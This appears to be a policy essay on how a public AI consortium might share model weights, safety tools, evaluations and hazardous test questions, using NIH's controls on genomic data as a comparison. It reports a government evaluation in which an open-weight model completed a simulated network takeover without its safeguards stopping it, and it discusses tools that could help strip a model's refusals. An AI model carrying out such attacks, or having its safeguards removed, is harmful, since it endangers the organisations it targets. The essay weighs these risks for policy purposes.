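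NIH has already applied these rules to AI models. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) warns that a model trained on controlled data might reveal some of that data. Researchers may share such a model, including its parameters, only with other approved users, and must delete it when the project ends. A consortium that trained a medical model on these records could not publish the weights under the current rules.

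Controlled access also leaves researchers dependent on whoever controls it. From 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases, in line with American rules on sensitive personal data, and NIH ended projects already under way. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, Chinese scientists had made heavy use of one of the databases, on cancer statistics. In October 2025 NIH extended the ban to human tissue and other samples, even those from which no one could be identified, with limited exceptions (WashU's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)* (2025)).

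A Chinese laboratory helped sequence the reference genome, and Chinese scientists can still download that sequence freely. They lost access only to the data that required permission. An international AI consortium could write its own access rules, but the country hosting its computers might still order it to exclude someone.

### What a free model can do for an attacker

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack by itself in one of its ten attempts,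 and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who targeted ten similar networks would have about a 65 percent chance of taking over at least one, if each attempt had the same chance and did not affect the others. Real attacks should be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not respond to actions that would normally set off alarms and contained a deliberate way in, and the testers gave the model its first foothold. But many small organisations have weak defences, and an attacker who runs a model on his own computers can keep trying without its developer noticing.

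Moonshot took more care with the next version. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as fears grew that more autonomous AI would strengthen hackers (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

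| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, probably because the new model is a much better programmer. It scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An attacker with enough compute could also train some of the missing material back in.

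DeepSeek's score raises a different problem, because an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can download DeepSeek's model. Withholding a model protects people only if it is more dangerous than what criminals can already get. But every developer can use this argument to justify a release, and free models then become steadily more dangerous even though each release seems to matter little. Moonshot's restraint would achieve more if DeepSeek and others agreed to do the same.

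### Which results of safety research are dangerous?

Most of what a safety consortium produced would be much less dangerous than a model. Blomquist and colleagues think testing tools and safety protocols can spread widely without losing their value. The rest of this ranking, from least to most risky, is a judgement, because nobody has measured how these risks compare.

| Output | Who needs it | What harm free release could do | Suggested release |
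|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Developers and testers everywhere | Developers could train models to pass | Publish |
| Test results | Governments, customers and researchers | Attackers learn which model suits them | Publish scores, but not working attacks |
| Tools for reading a model's internal workings | Safety researchers and auditors | Attackers could find and remove safeguards | Publish most |
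| Safety methods | Developers | Some also make models more capable | Publish most, after review |
| Hazardous test questions | A few specialist testers | Answers could help build a weapon | Share with vetted testers |
| Weights of a highly capable model | Researchers, companies and public services | Misuse that nobody can stop | Decide for each model |

Testing software such as Inspect is already free and contains little that an attacker couldn't write himself. Releasing test results is slightly riskier. Criminals could learn from the report on Kimi K3 that a model they would soon be able to download could attack a weak network and would not refuse. But they would have discovered this within days anyway, and the report was more useful to companies and governments used to relying on a developer's assurances. The two institutes published how far the model got, which is enough for a government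 to judge the danger.

The consortium should normally publish tools that show what makes a model refuse a request, because auditors need them to find hidden faults. Such a tool could also help someone remove the refusals, but it is of little use without the weights, and anyone who has the weights can often remove refusals by further training. The consortium might hold back a tool that made removal much easier.

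Safety methods are harder to judge because some of them also improve a model's abilities. Suppose a model attacks a network in 32 steps, and one mistake ends the attack. If it gets each step right 97 percent of the time, it succeeds in about 38 percent of attempts. A training method that raises its reliability on each step to 99 percent raises its success rate to about 72 percent. The same method would help a model that manages a hospital's records, which may be the only kind of use its inventors intended.

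Withholding all reliability research would be too cautious, since companies work on reliability for commercial reasons and will find many of the same methods. Reviewers could ask whether a method mostly makes models safer or more powerful, and whether others are likely to find it soon. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may work only with advanced models. For example, a small developer could read how to use a strong model to supervise other systems without having such a model.

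Hazardous test questions need much tighter control. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need difficult questions from experts and a reliable way to mark the answers. A complete set with answers might serve as a manual, and publishing it would also spoil the test for later models. Hacking tests can sometimes be public because a software company can fix the flaws they use, while there is no comparable quick fix for a disease. ExploitBench, for example, is a public test built on 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser.

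A developer could have its model tested on secret questions and receive only the score, much as geneticists use NIH's servers. But the developer could record the questions if the model ran on its own computers, and the consortium would hold the weights if the model ran on the consortium's. The developer and the consortium would need a secure computer that neither could inspect alone, or a contract that each trusted the other to keep.

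### The case for free weights

Anyone can examine published weights, so a consortium that released them could not easily conceal an embarrassing result. With ordinary software, such openness usually helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues doubt this will hold for highly capable AI, because faults in a model take longer to understand, are harder to correct and may survive in every product built on it. They would instead give selected researchers and auditors deeper access. These reviewers could find many of the same faults, but that depends on the consortium choosing people willing to criticise it.

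Releasing a model's weights also makes users independent of its developer. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or stops serving the country. The scientists whom NIH cut off in 2025 had no such protection. Even a well-run public consortium could lose its funding or come under political pressure, so its promise of permanent access would be less reliable than a downloaded copy.

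Poorer countries have the most to gain from this independence. Ho and colleagues warn that private companies may neglect some societies' languages and needs, charge more than those societies can afford, and restrict access so tightly that local developers can't adapt the models. With the weights, a university could train a model on its own country's languages and farming conditions. It would still need computers and staff, so the consortium might have to pay for those too.

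Even institutions that favour sharing have to weigh these benefits against the danger of misuse. In a foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, two directors of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring full openness of weights and training data could invite misuse and harm the public interest. Poorer countries might also suffer more from misuse. A health ministry with no security staff would struggle to stop an AI-assisted attack, just as a country with weak plant inspection is more exposed to infected seed.

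The case for publishing a modest model is strong. Apertus gives people a model they can inspect, in many languages, and criminals can already get stronger models for free. Publishing a consortium's most capable model would be much riskier, because it might give attackers new capabilities.

### From open release to withholding

Seger and colleagues recommend choosing among several forms of release and widening access in stages when that seems safe. A consortium could publish a model, share its weights with vetted users, offer it through a controlled interface, or keep it internal.

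Vetted users can study and adapt the weights, but any of them might leak a copy. If 100 institutions held the weights and each had a 1 percent chance of losing them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63 percent. With ten institutions, it would be about 10 percent. Vetting therefore suits a small number of research groups better than it suits every hospital that wants a model.

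NIH's experience shows that promises from vetted users also need checking. Congress's audit office recommended that NIH monitor more actively whether researchers followed its rules on genomic data. A committee that reviews every request can also be slow and may favour famous universities over small laboratories in poor countries.

With a controlled interface, staff can refuse dangerous requests, suspend suspicious accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. To do this, they would have to read or automatically scan some users' questions, which a hospital or a foreign ministry might not accept. Ho and colleagues add that a widely used model is hard to protect from imitation, so its abilities may spread even if the weights don't.

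Running an interface would also cost the consortium money, because it would pay for the compute behind every answer, whereas users who download weights pay for their own computers. If a million people each used $5 of compute a month, the bill would be $60 million a year. The consortium could charge rich users and subsidise others, or give each country a free allowance.

Withholding a model makes most sense as a temporary step. When a country imports seed, its quarantine agency may grow the plants in isolation before releasing them to breeders. A consortium could likewise keep a new model in-house while its staff used it to find and fix flaws in important software. Ho and colleagues suggest this kind of protective use, along with giving experts a head start on threats they will soon face from other systems. They also warn that a model good enough for this work would be exceptionally dangerous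 if stolen.

The head start may last only months, because open-weight models follow the leading ones so closely, and it is worth little if people don't use it. Suppose a consortium's model finds a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and the software's maker releases a fix. If 5 percent of the hospitals never install it, 50 are still exposed when an open-weight model with the same ability appears. Part of the consortium's money might be better spent helping those hospitals install the fix than guarding the model for longer.

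The consortium should also set conditions for loosening its restrictions. It could publish a model once models freely available elsewhere had the same dangerous abilities, or once tests showed that defenders could cope with those abilities. Without a review date, staff might keep withholding the model because nobody gets blamed for doing so.

### Is it still a commons if the best model is withheld?

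A commons can restrict who uses it. The long-lasting ones that Elinor Ostrom studied limited use but gave their members a say in the rules. By that standard, a consortium could withhold its best model weights and still run a commons, provided that the people who depended on the model could use it on fair terms and help decide the restrictions.

The model would be a club good if only the founding governments could use it. An interface open to the world would come closer to a commons, but users in countries without a vote would be customers who could lose access at any time. Giving those countries seats on the body that sets the access rules would do more to change this than giving them free accounts.

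One way to see whom such a commons serves is to compare how it treats two qualified researchers, one in Nairobi and one in Boston, who apply to use the same model for the same purpose. If the consortium applies the same rules to both, gives reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal to someone outside its staff, its restrictions could be about safety. If the researcher in Boston gets access because her government paid more, the restrictions are based on membership.

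The consortium could also run a commons for only some of its work. Its software, test results and most of its safety methods could be free to everyone, while the hazardous questions would be shared only among vetted testers and the strongest model would stay inside the consortium. This would help safety researchers a great deal, but it would do much less for a ministry that wanted its own powerful model. The consortium should tell such a ministry this before asking it to contribute.
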